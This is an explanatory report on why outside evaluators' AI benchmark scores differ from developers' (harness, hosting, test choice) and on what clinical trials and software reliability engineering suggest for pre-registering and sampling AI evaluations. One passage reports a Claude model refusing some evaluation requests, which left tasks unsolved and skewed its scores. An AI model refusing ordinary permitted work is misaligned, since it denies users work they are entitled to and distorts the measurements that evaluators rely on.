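An outsider who gives the same model the same tasks may still use a different harness, prompt or hosting service. The table shows how much these choices have changed scores. The prompt result comes from CAISI and the others from Epoch AI, which included a figure from the developer MiniMax. The Decoder read the hosting result off one of Epoch AI's charts.

| What changed | Model and test | Difference in score |
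|---|---|---|
| Prompt | GLM-5.2 on mathematics contests | 5–10% |
| Harness | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points |
| Programming interface | MiniMax's model on tau-bench | 23 points |
| Hosting service | GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond | about 40 points |

The hosting result is an extreme case. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some services and below 40% through others, mainly because the worst services returned errors, empty answers or answers that were cut off. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong answers. In its regular testing, it normally keeps retrying until the errors are gone, so its published scores should vary much less.

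Most of these faults lower the score, since cutting off an answer is far more likely to turn a success into a failure than the reverse. An outsider who gets a lower score than the developer may therefore have run the model badly. This is most likely just after a release, because hosting services make more mistakes with new models. Demand for independent scores is also highest then.

The developer may also have tuned the harness to the benchmark. Epoch AI warns of this risk but doesn't think everyone should use one standard harness for every purpose. A standard harness is better for comparing models. To find out how much a model can do, an evaluator needs the best harness available for it, which is often the developer's own product.

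The cause of a disagreement can be hard to identify. In an early case, OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but the researcher Alejandro Cuadron measured 30%, according to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*. This 19-point gap is larger than either harness effect in the table. The harness could still explain it, because Epoch AI found that weaker models depend more on the harness, and o1 is older than both models in the table.

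Refusals can also cause a gap between the scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some requests when evaluators used it through Anthropic's programming interface. Evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or pass the task to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis took the second option and recorded such handovers on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. If a model refused 8% of all tasks and solved 76% of the rest, an evaluator who counted refusals as failures would report about 70%. That figure would be right for a customer who gets the same refusals, but it would underestimate the model's ability.

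### Two disputed OpenAI scores

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The next-best model solved about 2%. When o3 went on sale the following April, Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, tested the model and found that it solved about 10%.

The two results came from different systems. BusinessGhana reported that the higher score probably came from a version with more computing power than the one on sale, and OpenAI had said at the time that it used "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10%, according to Dataconomy. The 25% was therefore probably genuine, but it wasn't the score of the product customers could buy four months later.

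In another case, from September 2026, OpenAI promoted a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out unfamiliar games without instructions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize, the organisation that built the test, ran the model twice. The model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and 62.7% with ARC Prize's.

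An outsider had therefore produced the score that OpenAI was promoting. A reader who checked only that the result could be repeated would have missed that the model failed more than a third of the test in another harness. The 99.9% score measures what Astra can do with software that OpenAI built for it. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models that ARC Prize ran in its own harness.

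OpenAI also revised five of the scores it had published for Astra at launch, and Fortune (2026) reported that some of them went up. A spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. If so, a difference of 2 or 3 points between a developer's score and an outsider's means very little, because the developer might not get the same score twice. But noise should lower scores about as often as it raises them, so it would be a poor explanation if nearly all of a developer's corrections were upwards.

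### When the outsider uses different tests

An outsider can confirm a developer's scores and still reach a different conclusion about the model, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI put it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The disagreement came mostly from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, where CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score, V4 Pro got 90% and Opus 4.6 got 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and Opus 4.6 got 60%.

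CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. However, its chart comparing DeepSeek's tests with CAISI's includes only the CAISI tests on which V4 Pro lagged. In the full results, V4 Pro slightly beat Opus 4.6 on a science test and three mathematics contests. The eight-month lag is an average over five equally weighted fields, so it would be smaller for mathematics alone and might be larger for programming.

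CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2 two months later. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured only 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. (CAISI's latest assessment, of GLM-5.3 in September, covers cyber capabilities, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, note.)

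Such a gap has at least two possible explanations, and the scores aren't enough to tell which is right. Z.ai may have trained or tuned its model on material close to the public benchmarks, which would raise its scores there but not on a private test. Or PortBench may require a skill that the public benchmarks hardly measure, which would mean the model has a real weakness but the public scores are sound.

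Keeping PortBench private protects it from the first problem but prevents other researchers from repeating CAISI's test. CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a competitor in AI, so it isn't disinterested either. CAISI's result on GPQA Diamond is easier to check, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and the questions and rerun the test.

### Where developers report alone

Most of the evidence that outsiders get the same score as developers comes from tests that leave little room for differences in how they are run. In GPQA Diamond, for example, the model gets a question and four options, and a program checks the letter it chose. An agentic test also needs tools, a working environment, limits on time and cost, and rules for what happens when something breaks.

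Outside scores are also missing most often for agentic benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, compared with 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Most agentic results in the database still have an outside source, but the database draws heavily on public leaderboards, so it probably misses many tests that developers run only in-house.

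None of the agentic results in the database were published with both the agent's setup and the limits on its work. An outsider repeating a multiple-choice test can guess the missing settings and probably come within a few points of the developer's score. On an agentic test, a wrong guess about the harness alone could lower the score by 10 or 15 points, and nobody could then tell whether the developer's score had been too high.

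Outsiders can't try to reproduce Anthropic's 76% figure because the sessions behind it are private. They can test open-ended work on new tasks, but a different result could come from the change in tasks as easily as from an error in Anthropic's figure.

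## How do clinical trials handle a sponsor that tests its own product?

A drug company has to show that a new medicine works before selling it, and it usually runs or pays for the trials itself. As the trial's sponsor, it chooses which patients can take part, defines what counts as an improvement and pays the people who measure it. An AI developer that publishes its own success rate is in much the same position. But medical researchers have had half a century to find out how such results go wrong, and they have measured how well many of the safeguards work.

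The basic design is the randomised trial, in which chance decides whether each patient gets the new drug or a comparison treatment, often a placebo (a dummy pill). With enough patients, the two groups will be similar at the start, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the drug. Randomisation does not prevent bias afterwards, when people pick the outcome to report, decide which patients to count and judge how each one fared.

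### Naming the outcome in advance

A heart trial can record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and dozens of other outcomes. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each outcome has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one such difference among *k* outcomes is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 40% for ten outcomes. The chance is 22% if only differences in the drug's favour count. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can therefore report success for a useless drug fairly often.

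To prevent this, researchers enter a trial's main measure of success, called the primary outcome, in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov before the trial starts. The registry records the date of each entry, so readers can check whether the published outcome is the one the researchers named beforehand. This is a form of pre-registration. For an AI test, it would mean publishing the tasks, the measure of success and the planned analysis before anyone knows the results.

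*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Only 2 of the 25 later trials (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

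Registration and date coincide perfectly in this sample, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledged both points and did not claim that registration caused the drop. They found that a tougher comparison was an unlikely explanation, since about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo.

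Their best evidence that registration had an effect comes from within the later group. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials, close to the share before 2000.

Registration works only if somebody compares the registry with the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial that the researchers hadn't declared as new.

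Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. That figure includes changes to minor outcomes, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether any change had affected a trial's conclusions. More worryingly, 19% of the trials left out at least one primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review, which found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could examine its effect.

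A change of outcome can be legitimate if the researchers declare it. Goldacre and colleagues added two measures to their study that weren't in their original plan, and said so. They objected to undeclared changes, and wrote to the journals about every one of the 58 trials. Registration had made the switching visible, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs, although both had endorsed the reporting guideline that their authors had broken.

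### Publishing the failures

A company can report each published trial accurately and still mislead readers by not publishing its failed trials. Researchers can measure this for medicines because a company seeking approval in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials of the drug.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals.

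| The FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in agreement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials in published articles, 48 (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The published articles also made the drugs look about 32% more effective than the full data did. The drugs still worked better than placebo on average when the failed trials were included, so selective publication had exaggerated a real effect.

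Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, the law required companies to register trials and post results. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive, while 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%) appeared as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs.

Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness as the difference in scores between the drug and placebo groups, relative to how much patients' scores vary. For the older drugs, this effect was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals. For the newer ones, it was 0.24 and 0.29. The journals' exaggeration had therefore fallen from about a third to about a fifth. It disappeared when they counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, though this leaves out many of the doses that had failed.

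Most of the remaining problem came from two drugs, vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. Five of the seven vilazodone trials failed, and none of the five appeared in a journal. The company behind desvenlafaxine published two failed trials in a single article, which used a different method of handling patients who had dropped out and reported a significant benefit. Turner and colleagues found no such bias for the two newest drugs. They thought the new rules had helped, but noted that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to much of the improvement even without them. Enforcement was weak, and more than $5 billion in potential fines for missing results went uncollected.

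A journal can remove the incentive by deciding, before anyone has the results, whether to publish a study. Under this system, known as Registered Reports, reviewers assess only the question and the method. More than 300 journals offered it by 2021, but few of the major medical journals did.

### Counting every patient

Some patients in a trial stop taking their pills, move away or turn out not to have met the entry conditions. If researchers drop them from the analysis, the groups may no longer be comparable. Even leaving out those who didn't take the drug is risky, because people who follow instructions differ from those who don't. In an early heart trial, the Coronary Drug Project, patients who reliably took their pills lived longer than those who didn't, even if the pills were placebos.

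The standard remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers count every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened later. They also publish a flow diagram showing how many patients entered the trial, received each treatment, dropped out and were included in the final analysis. CONSORT, the guideline that the journals in the COMPare study had endorsed, recommends this diagram, and its 2025 revision kept the recommendation. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, the share of articles with such a diagram rose from 17% before 2000 to 56% afterwards.

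The Anturane Reinfarction Trial shows how a few exclusions can affect a trial's result. Starting in 1975, the drug company Ciba-Geigy tested Anturane, a gout medicine, on more than 1,500 people who had recently had a heart attack. The trial was randomised and placebo-controlled, and neither patients nor their doctors were supposed to know who was taking the drug. In *Data Quality*, Temple (2018) describes how the result did not stand up to his review for the FDA.

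The company reported 62 deaths from heart disease in the placebo group and 43 in the Anturane group, a 31% reduction that was very close to statistical significance. But it had left out nine patients after they died, eight of them in the Anturane group. It said that three had not taken their pills properly and that six should never have entered the trial, for instance because they had another illness.

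| Deaths from heart disease | Placebo | Anturane | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the company reported them | 62 | 43 | 31% | 0.058 |
| With the nine excluded patients | 63 | 51 | 19% | over 0.2 |
| With deaths outside the planned time window too | 82 | 65 | 21% | 0.16 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. With the nine patients back in the analysis, the p-value was too high to support a claim that Anturane saved lives. Each exclusion may have seemed reasonable on its own, but if the nine patients had been equally likely to come from either group, the chance of eight or more coming from the Anturane group would have been only about 2%. Temple never found out how it had happened, partly because a key analyst had died in a car accident.

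When a company excludes patients matters more than how many it excludes. If it removes a patient for being too old before anything has happened to him, the result can't have influenced the decision. If it removes him after he dies, his death may have influenced the decision, and Temple considers it a fatal flaw if the person deciding also knows which drug he took.

Sponsors can also miss outcomes by ending follow-up too soon. In APPROVe, a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), researchers recorded heart attacks and strokes only until 14 days after a patient stopped taking the drug. In those data, the extra risk seemed to begin only after about 18 months of treatment. When the researchers and the sponsor went back and followed the patients for at least another year, the two groups diverged from the beginning, and the risk on rofecoxib was about 1.8 times as high as on placebo.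 A success rate that covers only what happened during a coding session also misses any failures that appear later.

### Judging without knowing the treatment

The strongest finding in the Anturane trial was that the company counted 24 sudden deaths in the placebo group and 6 in the Anturane group in the first six months. An advisory committee of outside experts recommended that the FDA approve the drug for preventing sudden death, even though the trial was planned to test a different outcome.

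The result depended on the cause assigned to each death, and the rules for assigning causes were vague. For example, two patients died suddenly within four weeks of a second heart attack. The company attributed the death of the patient on Anturane to the heart attack but classified the death of the patient on placebo as sudden. When Temple reviewed about half of all the deaths, he found many such inconsistencies, nearly all in the drug's favour. His corrections changed the count of early sudden deaths from 24 on placebo and 6 on Anturane to 18 on placebo and 11 on Anturane.

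Temple's own count is not a reliable replacement. He worked alone, knew which treatment each patient had received and concentrated on the early sudden deaths, so his check was one-sided, like an AI developer's check of only the failures. He recognised this and concluded only that the classification was too unreliable to use.

Trials usually protect against bias by blinding the people who assess the patients, as OpenAI did with its GDPval graders. The best way to measure the benefit is to have blinded and unblinded people assess the same outcome in the same trial. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials that had done this. For subjective outcomes with two possible answers, such as "improved" or "not improved", they found that the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was on average 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors, according to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design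 Biases in Randomized Trials*.

An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome in the two groups, so a lower ratio makes the new treatment look better. Suppose two AI models each succeed on half of their tasks. If graders favoured the new model as much as those unblinded assessors favoured the new treatment, it would appear to succeed on 61% of its tasks and its competitor on 50%. This is only an illustration, and the medical estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

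Blinding seems to matter much less when outcomes need little interpretation. In studies that mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, the corresponding ratio was 1.01, or almost no difference. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, found moderate-certainty evidence of exaggeration from comparisons within the same trials, but only low-certainty evidence from comparisons between different trials, which can differ in many other ways. According to the title of another review, *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported* in open trials, where patients or doctors know the treatment.

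Large trials often add a central committee that reviews the events reported by hospitals and applies one definition to all of them. This process, called adjudication, can itself be disputed. In PLATO, a trial with over 18,000 patients in 43 countries, researchers compared AstraZeneca's blood-thinning drug ticagrelor with an older drug, clopidogrel. Ticagrelor performed better, and regulators around the world approved it.

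Doctors at the trial's hospitals had reported 580 heart attacks on ticagrelor and 618 on clopidogrel, while the committee counted 610 and 689. The two groups were almost equal in size, so patients on ticagrelor had about 6% fewer heart attacks by the hospitals' count and about 11% fewer by the committee's. By a rough calculation, chance could easily explain the hospitals' difference but not the committee's.

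Critics see the widening gap as a sign of bias. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* examined the question with an adjudication dataset that the FDA released. In *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*, Doshi (2024) revisited the evidence for the drug's advantage. According to BMJ Group's *Investigation raises new concerns over landmark trial*, he obtained primary trial records through a freedom of information request and found problems in how the data had been reported.

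In the committee's defense, its members worked to a definition fixed in advance and also reviewed suspicious blood tests, so they should have found heart attacks that the hospitals had missed. More accurate diagnosis can also legitimately increase the measured difference between two treatments, because random mistakes tend to make them look alike. The counts don't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require a second blinded committee to review a random sample of the patients' records, including those in which the first committee found no heart attack.

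The same problem can arise when an AI developer replaces its engineers' verdicts with a model judge's. If the developer published the success rate under both, readers could at least see how much the rate depends on the grader.

### The regulator's copy of the data

Experts and journal editors had accepted the Anturane result. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the final report in January 1980 with a supportive editorial. The FDA rejected the drug three months later because its staff had looked at the patients' records, not just the company's summary.

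They became suspicious when officials at the National Institutes of Health mentioned that one patient's cause of death had changed between reports. The company had first submitted typed copies of the case records, without the forms on which hospitals had described each death. An FDA reviewer insisted on the handwritten originals and the missing forms, which Temple used to check the classifications.

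Regulators can also send inspectors to the hospitals where a trial took place to compare the submitted data with laboratory results and patient notes. These inspections are the main protection against invented data. Temple mentions cases in which investigators made up blood pressure readings and were caught because the numbers never changed between visits.

The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before the trial begins, so a company can't hide a failed trial from the agency or quietly switch the outcome it measures, as it might in a journal. The agency's files also help outsiders years later, as they did in the studies of antidepressants and PLATO.

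Even so, the sponsor seems to influence the result. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results about a quarter more often than other studies, and that standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Companies may be better at picking drugs that will work. They can also tilt an otherwise well-run trial towards their product by comparing it with a weak competitor, or by choosing a dose or group of patients that suits it.

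Companies helped fund or supply 23 of the 25 later heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, yet nearly all of them showed no benefit. A public institute was closely involved in most of these trials, so company money is evidently less of a problem when someone outside the company helps choose the question.

### Which safeguards suit AI tests?

A full account of exclusions would be the easiest safeguard to copy, because it would take the developer almost no work to produce. A flow diagram would show how many sessions the developer dropped and why, so readers could recalculate the success rate, for example by counting as failures the sessions that engineers abandoned.

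Blinding the graders would also help, particularly with open-ended work, where grading is as subjective as deciding a cause of death in a trial. Blinding is imperfect in both fields, because side effects often reveal who is taking the real drug and a model's style can reveal which answers it wrote. Trials deal with this partly by keeping the person who measures the outcome away from the one who asks about side effects. Similarly, a developer could give its graders only the finished code and the test results, without the conversation that produced them.

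A trial of an antidepressant has to compare it with a placebo because depression often lifts without treatment. Software bugs rarely go away on their own, so a developer can count a model's successes without a control group. But a developer needs one to claim that a model made people faster or better at their work, so METR randomly assigned people to a newer or an older model in its pilot on speeding up a training program.

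AI benchmarks are also easier to repeat than clinical trials. Nobody will rerun PLATO to settle an argument about heart attacks, but an outsider with access to the model and the tasks can rerun a benchmark in days. Public benchmarks therefore have less need for some of medicine's paperwork. But a developer can also more easily repeat a test until it gets a good score, so a pre-registration should state how many runs the developer will do and how it will combine the results.

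Publishing the plan is harder in AI because published tasks can end up in a model's training data and improve its results, whereas patients can't do better in a trial by reading the registry. A developer could instead give the tasks to a third party, or publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them. A hash is a short code calculated from the file. It doesn't reveal the tasks, but it would no longer match the file if anyone changed them. The developer or an auditor can later check the file against the hash to confirm that it holds the original tasks.

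Pre-registration carries little risk of leaking the tasks when a success rate is based on real usage, as Anthropic's 76% is, because the tasks don't exist yet. Before the month begins, a developer could publish how it defines the difficulty tiers, which judge model it will use and with what instructions, its rules for exclusions and how many sessions it will sample. It couldn't then adjust any of these to improve the result. Employees would still decide which problems to give the model, so the mix of tasks could still change.

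Speed is a more serious obstacle. More than four years passed between the start of the Anturane trial and the FDA's decision, but the drug did not change in that time. An AI model may have a successor within two months. Developers could address this by registering a procedure once, applying it to every release, and publishing any change to the procedure with a date and a reason.

But no regulator has the FDA's power over the success rates that AI developers report. Drug companies hand over their records because they can't sell the drug otherwise, whereas an AI developer can publish a success rate without anyone's approval. The COMPare results suggest that voluntary promises would achieve less, since all five journals had endorsed the reporting rules and still published articles that broke them. Pre-registration also wouldn't make an easy task set representative.

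### Pre-registration for AI evaluations

Some people who work on AI evaluation have already proposed pre-registration or used parts of it. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw any results. Reuel and colleagues registered the plan for their literature review in advance, and their framework for reporting AI tests includes pre-registration of the test's design. But they assigned pre-registration to separate registries, not to the system that collects published results, because developers' publications seldom contain evidence of design decisions.

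The most specific proposal concerns dangerous capabilities. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist that all three researchers had helped to write.

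One checklist item covers what results would have changed the developer's conclusion and whether the developer registered these conditions beforehand. None of the three reports specified these conditions concretely, although OpenAI used thresholds internally and Anthropic published one for each benchmark. Reed and colleagues wanted developers to also explain how several results together would have changed the conclusion.

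They proposed that developers publicly pre-register a list of results that would indicate substantially higher risk than expected. The list would not be binding, because the science is young and a developer may have good reasons to change its interpretation. This is a weak commitment, but it resembles the rule in medicine that researchers may change an outcome if they disclose the change. In these tests a developer would usually prefer a low score, so the list would make it harder to explain away a high one.

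Their comparison also shows how detailed a pre-registration has to be. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology when they had to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio, which built the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed this method, since SecureBio published its recommendation afterwards. But a plan that named only the benchmark would have allowed either scoring method, and the two lead to different conclusions about whether o3 was better than o1.

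The sample included only three reports from one spring and covered a single type of risk, and some of the judgements were subjective. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

For open-ended tasks, a developer can't write down the right answers in advance, but it can test its instructions for graders and then register them. It could have several people grade the same set of past sessions, find where they disagree, and publish how it will treat such cases before the new sessions begin. The organisers of the Anturane trial never tested their classification of deaths, and Temple didn't know how unstable it was until he started to read the files.

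## How does software reliability engineering handle the same problem?

Software reliability engineers estimate how often a program will fail in use. Since the 1970s they have worked on how to choose tests that represent the work a product will do, a problem that pre-registration can't solve.

The central rule in software reliability engineering is that a failure rate is meaningful only for a particular pattern of use. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) points out that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Similarly, a word processor that crashes whenever someone prints a table is unreliable for an accountant but may never fail for a novelist.

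Engineers describe the pattern of use with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of demand a system receives and how often each occurs. A demand is one occasion when the system has to do something, such as forward a call or shut down a reactor. Tests support a claim about the failure rate only if the tester draws them at random from that profile.

### Musa's method

John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs, turned this rule into a working procedure, which he set out for engineers in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). In a later article, StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he illustrated it with Fone Follower, a lightly disguised AT&T service that forwards a subscriber's calls and faxes to other numbers. The parts that matter for a failure rate are these:

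1. List the operations. An operation is one complete job, such as forwarding a fax or accepting a new phone number.
2. Estimate how often each one occurs. Musa advised engineers to look for records from an earlier release or a similar product. The business case for a new product usually contains estimates too.
3. Divide the tests in the same proportions. Faxes made up 17% of Fone Follower's use, so they got 85 of the 500 test cases.
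4. Pick the cases within each operation at random, for example from the various kinds of number that a fax could go to.
5. Run the tests in random order, with frequencies that follow the profile, and count the failures. Musa defined a failure as any departure from what users need, whether or not the specification mentions it.

Musa also gave extra tests to operations that were rare but critical. This helps engineers find dangerous faults, but the overall pass rate no longer matches the success rate in actual use. To correct this, they have to weight each operation's result by how often the operation occurs in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this correction for AI systems when an existing set of tests doesn't match the expected use.

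According to Musa, customers reported a tenth as many problems with an AT&T switching system after the company adopted his methods, and testing took half as long. This is weak evidence, because it compares two releases of one product and Musa taught courses on the method. The case for random sampling rests more on the mathematics than on this result.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a program fails on a random demand with probability *q*. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A tester who wants confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *q* needs enough tests to make this at most 1 − *C*:

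*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *q*)

To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 tests without a failure, which is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) rounded up. A program that failed 1% of the time or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. At this level of confidence, the number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed maximum failure rate, so claiming a maximum ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

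Engineers call this demonstration testing. They used it at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, on the software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Passing all 5,000 would give just over 99% confidence in that claim.

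A tester can also allow for failures, but with one failure allowed, the 1% claim needs 473 tests instead of 299. The tester has to choose the plan before testing, because a developer who could add tests after every unlucky result would have more than a 5% chance of passing a bad program. When failures are common, as with Anthropic's 76% success rate, the tester can use an ordinary margin of error instead of the formula, but the tasks still have to be a random sample of the use that the rate describes.

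### What breaks the result?

The most obvious threat is a developer who chooses the tests. Suppose a program always fails on 5% of the demands it meets in use, and the developer avoids those demands in testing. The program will pass every test, whether there are 299 or 299,000.

The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it misses 30% of them, like the invented judge in the earlier grading example, 299 passes show only that detectable failures occur less than 1% of the time, and the real failure rate could be as high as 1.4%. If a grader never detects one kind of failure, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis, no number of extra tests will reveal it. Sizewell B's testers could detect failures more easily, since the correct response to almost any simulated accident was to shut down the reactor.

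If a developer fixes the program between tests, the earlier passes no longer count, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Suppose the program fails test 200 of 299, the developer corrects the fault, and the new version passes the remaining 99. Those 99 passes show only that the new version fails less than about 3% of the time. In nuclear work, engineers therefore restart the tests from the beginning after each correction. They also need new tests, because a developer who keeps adjusting a program until it passes the same 299 has shown only that it can handle those. By the same logic, an AI developer that changes its model or harness during an evaluation has tested two products and can't combine their results into one success rate.

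Finally, the tests have to be independent. Three hundred tests on near-copies of one bug provide little more evidence than a single test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives more cautious bounds for an assessor who doubts that the results are independent.

### When the use changes

Even a well-chosen set of tests goes out of date when people start to use the product differently. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how much this can weaken the result. For a system that has passed every test, the upper bound on its failure probability is approximately

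bound = (largest value of *p*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) × ln(1 / (1 − *C*))

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of real demands in class *i*, and *n*ᵢ is the number of tests in that class. The class with the largest *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ determines the bound.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand. One class is so rare that it gets only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. As long as real use matches the tests, the failure probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But if the rare class grows to 10.2% of use, the bound rises to 4%. Six passes can't rule out a system that fails on 39% of the demands in that class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%. (The simple formula gives 5.1% here, because it errs on the side of caution.)

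Bishop and Povyakalo also calculated how far extra tests would protect the result.

| Test plan | Number of tests | Bound if use stays as expected | Highest bound if any one class grows by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3,000 | 0.10% | 4.0% |
| 300 extra tests in the rare class | 3,300 | 0.10% | about 0.2% |
| 300 extra tests in every class | 4,500 | 0.08% | 0.10% |

Adding 10% more tests, all in the rare class, is therefore enough to remove most of the risk. These are worst cases. A system that passed all six tests in the rare class may well never fail there, but six tests are too few to establish that.

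A developer can also keep monitoring the product after release. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a method that tracks how people use a system, recalculates the risk when their usage changes, and adds tests to lower it again.

### Very rare failures

Demonstration testing becomes impractical when the claimed reliability is high enough. Aviation rules required certain systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined what it would take to test such a claim. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

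Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. To expect a billion hours without failure, that person would have to watch the program for a billion hours or start with strong reasons to trust it.

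Extrapolating from the debugging process doesn't solve the problem either. In data that Littlewood and Strigini took from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The common faults appear early, and the remaining ones are so rare that each takes longer to find and improves the program less when removed. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a small experimental program and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 340,000 years.

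Littlewood and Strigini allowed one exception, for systems that receive demands rarely but that testers can run quickly. Cheaper computing has since made such testing easier. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that engineers could now simulate very long tests, but that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the grader could be trusted. They also said they had never set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

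Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Bishop took up the question in the title of *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* Strigini (2025) observed in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong, without anyone having acted in bad faith.

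These limits matter when a developer claims that its agent almost never does something harmful, such as deleting a user's files. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one session in a million, the developer would need about 3 million random sessions without a single case, and a grader that would detect any case that occurred. The limits don't matter for a success rate of 76%, because a few hundred random tasks are enough to estimate it.

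### Who does the testing?

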